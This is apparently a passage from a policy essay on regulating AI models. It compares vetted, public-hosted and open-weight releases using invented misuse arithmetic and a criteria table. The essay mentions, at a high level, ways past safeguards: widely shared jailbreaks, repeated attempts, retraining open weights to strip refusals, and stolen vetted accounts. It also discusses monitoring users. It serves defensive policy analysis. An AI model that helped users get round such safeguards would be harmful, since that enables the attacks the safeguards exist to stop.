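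Checking who users are can keep some attackers out, and people who have given their real names may be less willing to attempt an attack. If they do, investigators know where to start. Monitoring can catch users who pass the checks and later misuse the model. Requiring a credit card number helps only a little, since criminals use stolen cards and buy access through resellers. The checks also have to match the threat, which the June order's nationality test did not.

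Vetting is a burden for everyone involved. A large bank can fill in the forms, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for her, even though her security matters to thousands of companies. Detailed monitoring also requires the developer to read, or have software read, some very sensitive conversations.

Hosted and open-weight models differ mainly in whether users can remove the safeguards. Because anyone can retrain downloaded weights, a regulator should give an open-weight model little or no credit for its trained refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract, but it makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers in the same field.

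A regulator has to weigh all this against what defenders gain. Strict safeguards on hosted models can block defenders' legitimate security work. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building, and can adapt it to its own software. The gain is hard to measure, since a prevented attack usually leaves no trace. But a regulator who ignores it will restrict too much, though looking only at sales will lead to too little restriction.

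### An estimate of successful misuse

Simple arithmetic helps to show which of these factors matter most. Ignoring repeat attempts for now:

expected successes = users × share who would attack × share of attacks that get through

The earlier example assumed that one user in a million would attempt a serious attack and that the public version's safeguards stop 99% of attacks. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of successful attacks by the 1,000 people with an unprotected model, who are now vetted, is still 0.001. Among 100 million public users, 100 would try and one would succeed, which is 1,000 times as many successful attacks as from the vetted group. To match the vetted release, the public safeguards would have to stop 99.999% of attacks.

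All of these figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Release | What changes | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing | 1 |
| Public | Safeguards stop 99.9% of attacks | 0.1 |
| Public | Each attacker makes up to 3 attempts before losing the account | 3 |
| Public | Each attacker makes up to 20 attempts | 18 |
| Public | Somebody posts a jailbreak that always works | 100 |
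| Vetted | Nothing | 0.001 |
| Vetted | Vetting keeps out nine attackers in ten | 0.0001 |
| Vetted | There is also a 1% chance that an outsider steals an account and succeeds | 0.011 |
| Vetted | The 1,000 "users" are organisations, each with 500 staff who have access | 0.5 |

The rows with repeated attempts treat each attempt as independent, which overstates the attacker's chance of success. Even so, the difference between three attempts and 20 shows how much account monitoring can add to a safeguard that is already fairly good.

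The first vetted row assumes that vetted people are as likely to attack as anyone else. Good vetting should lower that rate, and the table shows a tenfold reduction. But the reduction makes almost no difference if outsiders can steal accounts, because nearly all the risk then comes from the stolen account. Attackers also have a reason to target this group, since its version of the model has no safeguards. Beyond a certain point, a developer would do better to spend money on securing accounts than on more background checks.

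The last row may be the most important in practice. If each of the thousand users is a company that shares its access widely, half a million people have access to the model, and the expected number of successes is half that of the public release. A regulator should therefore ask how many people can use the model rather than how many contracts the developer has signed.

For an open-weight model, the relevant number is how many people in the world would misuse it and can get the hardware to run it, not how many ordinary users it has. Only a million people might download the model, which would include one attacker at the assumed rate, but the other 99 attackers who had been using the hosted model have every reason to download it too.

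The arithmetic also gives every success the same weight. If someone with the unrestricted model did 1,000 times as much damage as someone who got past the public safeguards, the vetted and public releases would carry the same risk. That is unlikely for most attacks, but more plausible if the vetted user is a skilled insider and the public user has extracted only a single piece of code.

Benefits can also change the ranking. Suppose each of the 1,000 vetted users is a defender who prevents 0.01 attacks over the same period, for a total of 10. Suppose also that 100,000 of the 100 million public users are defenders who get less help from the restricted version and prevent 0.001 attacks each. They prevent 100 in total, while the public release causes one. An official who counted prevented attacks as well as misuse would choose the public release, even though the vetted release causes fewer attacks.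 If a working jailbreak then spread, the public release would cause as many attacks as it prevented.

### Five products compared

The table applies each criterion to five products. "Lighter" and "stricter" describe how a regulator would treat the product if it used that criterion alone. The graphics card is a fast consumer card, and the open-weight model has the same measured ability as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

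| Criterion | Encrypted messaging app | Gaming graphics card | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, vetted users | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer availability | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter | Stricter | Lighter |
| Training compute | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Probably stricter | Same as Fable 5 | Unclear: better methods may have needed less |
| Tested ability | Lighter | Lighter for one, stricter for thousands | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
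| Risk added beyond substitutes | Lighter: many equivalents | Lighter for one | Disputed | Stricter while it leads | Stricter if it is the first of its kind |
| Reach | Stricter if very popular | Poor fit | Stricter | Lighter | Unclear: nobody can count the copies |
| Can the seller withdraw it? | Partly: it can close its servers | No: stricter | Yes: lighter | Yes: lighter | No: stricter |
| Are users vetted and monitored? | No: stricter | Only for large orders | Monitored, not vetted | Both: lighter | Neither: stricter |
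| Can users remove safeguards? | Few to remove | Few to remove | They can only try to bypass them | It has fewer to begin with | Yes: stricter |
| Gain to defenders | High: lighter | Modest | High, but safeguards block some work | Very high for each user: lighter | High: lighter |

The criteria conflict most over the open-weight model. A regulator judging by availability would leave it alone, while one judging by whether anyone can withdraw it, vet its users or preserve its safeguards would consider it the most worrying product in the table. Both judgements rest on the fact that anyone can copy the model. That is a good reason not to require an export licence after publication, and an equally good reason to examine the model before it is published.

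Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are harder to compare. Tests of ability can't distinguish them, and Fable 5 looks safer if judged by availability, but Mythos 5 looks safer if judged by reach and vetting. In the estimate above, Mythos 5's vetted release usually comes out safer, which supports the government's decision in June to restore it first. But that result depends on Anthropic's vetting and account security, so a regulator would have to inspect both before relying on the estimate.

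The messaging app shows that the distribution criteria are weak when nobody looks at ability. The company can't read messages or vet its users, and it may have hundreds of millions of users. Someone who used only those criteria would regulate the app more strictly than Mythos 5. The app's popularity doesn't make it a tool for attacking power stations, though there may be good reasons to make a very popular app protect children or respond to complaints. For the graphics card, most of the criteria don't measure what matters, which is how many cards one buyer has collected.

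### What combining the criteria would cost

A regulator that used all of these criteria together would have to decide how many flags should trigger a review. Suppose there are five criteria, each of which flags 10% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones, and suppose their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the regulator will catch nearly every dangerous model but will also review 41% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9^5). If all five are required, it will review almost no harmless models but will miss 41% of the dangerous ones. Real criteria overlap, which would lower both figures but not remove the trade-off.

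Staffing is the other constraint. If a full review takes four people six weeks, then reviewing 700 models a year, roughly the number that Chinese companies had filed by the end of 2025, would take about 365 full-time reviewers. If a quick screen for compute and tested ability cut the list to 30, the regulator would need about 16. That saving justifies a screen that makes some mistakes, as long as officials can add a model to the list later.

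This suggests using the criteria in order. Tests of ability would identify which models deserve a closer look, and a separate count of users would catch popular services whose harms don't depend on advanced abilities. The distribution criteria would then determine what to require of each capable model: stronger account security for one with vetted users, tests of the safeguards for a public hosted model, and a review before publication for an open-weight one. This would take less work than scoring every product on every criterion, and the messaging app would never reach the distribution criteria, where its lack of vetting would count against it.

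Developers would bear some of the burden too, because they would have to share figures on users, refusals and closed accounts that many now treat as trade secrets, and would find the outcome harder to predict than under a single published number. They might also divide a product to stay under a threshold, for instance by selling one model through several subsidiaries and reporting each one's users separately.

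The regulator would need to review a model again each time its developer changed how it was distributed, even if the model itself stayed the same. For example, a developer might start with 100 vetted companies, open the service to the public in the spring and publish the weights in the autumn.
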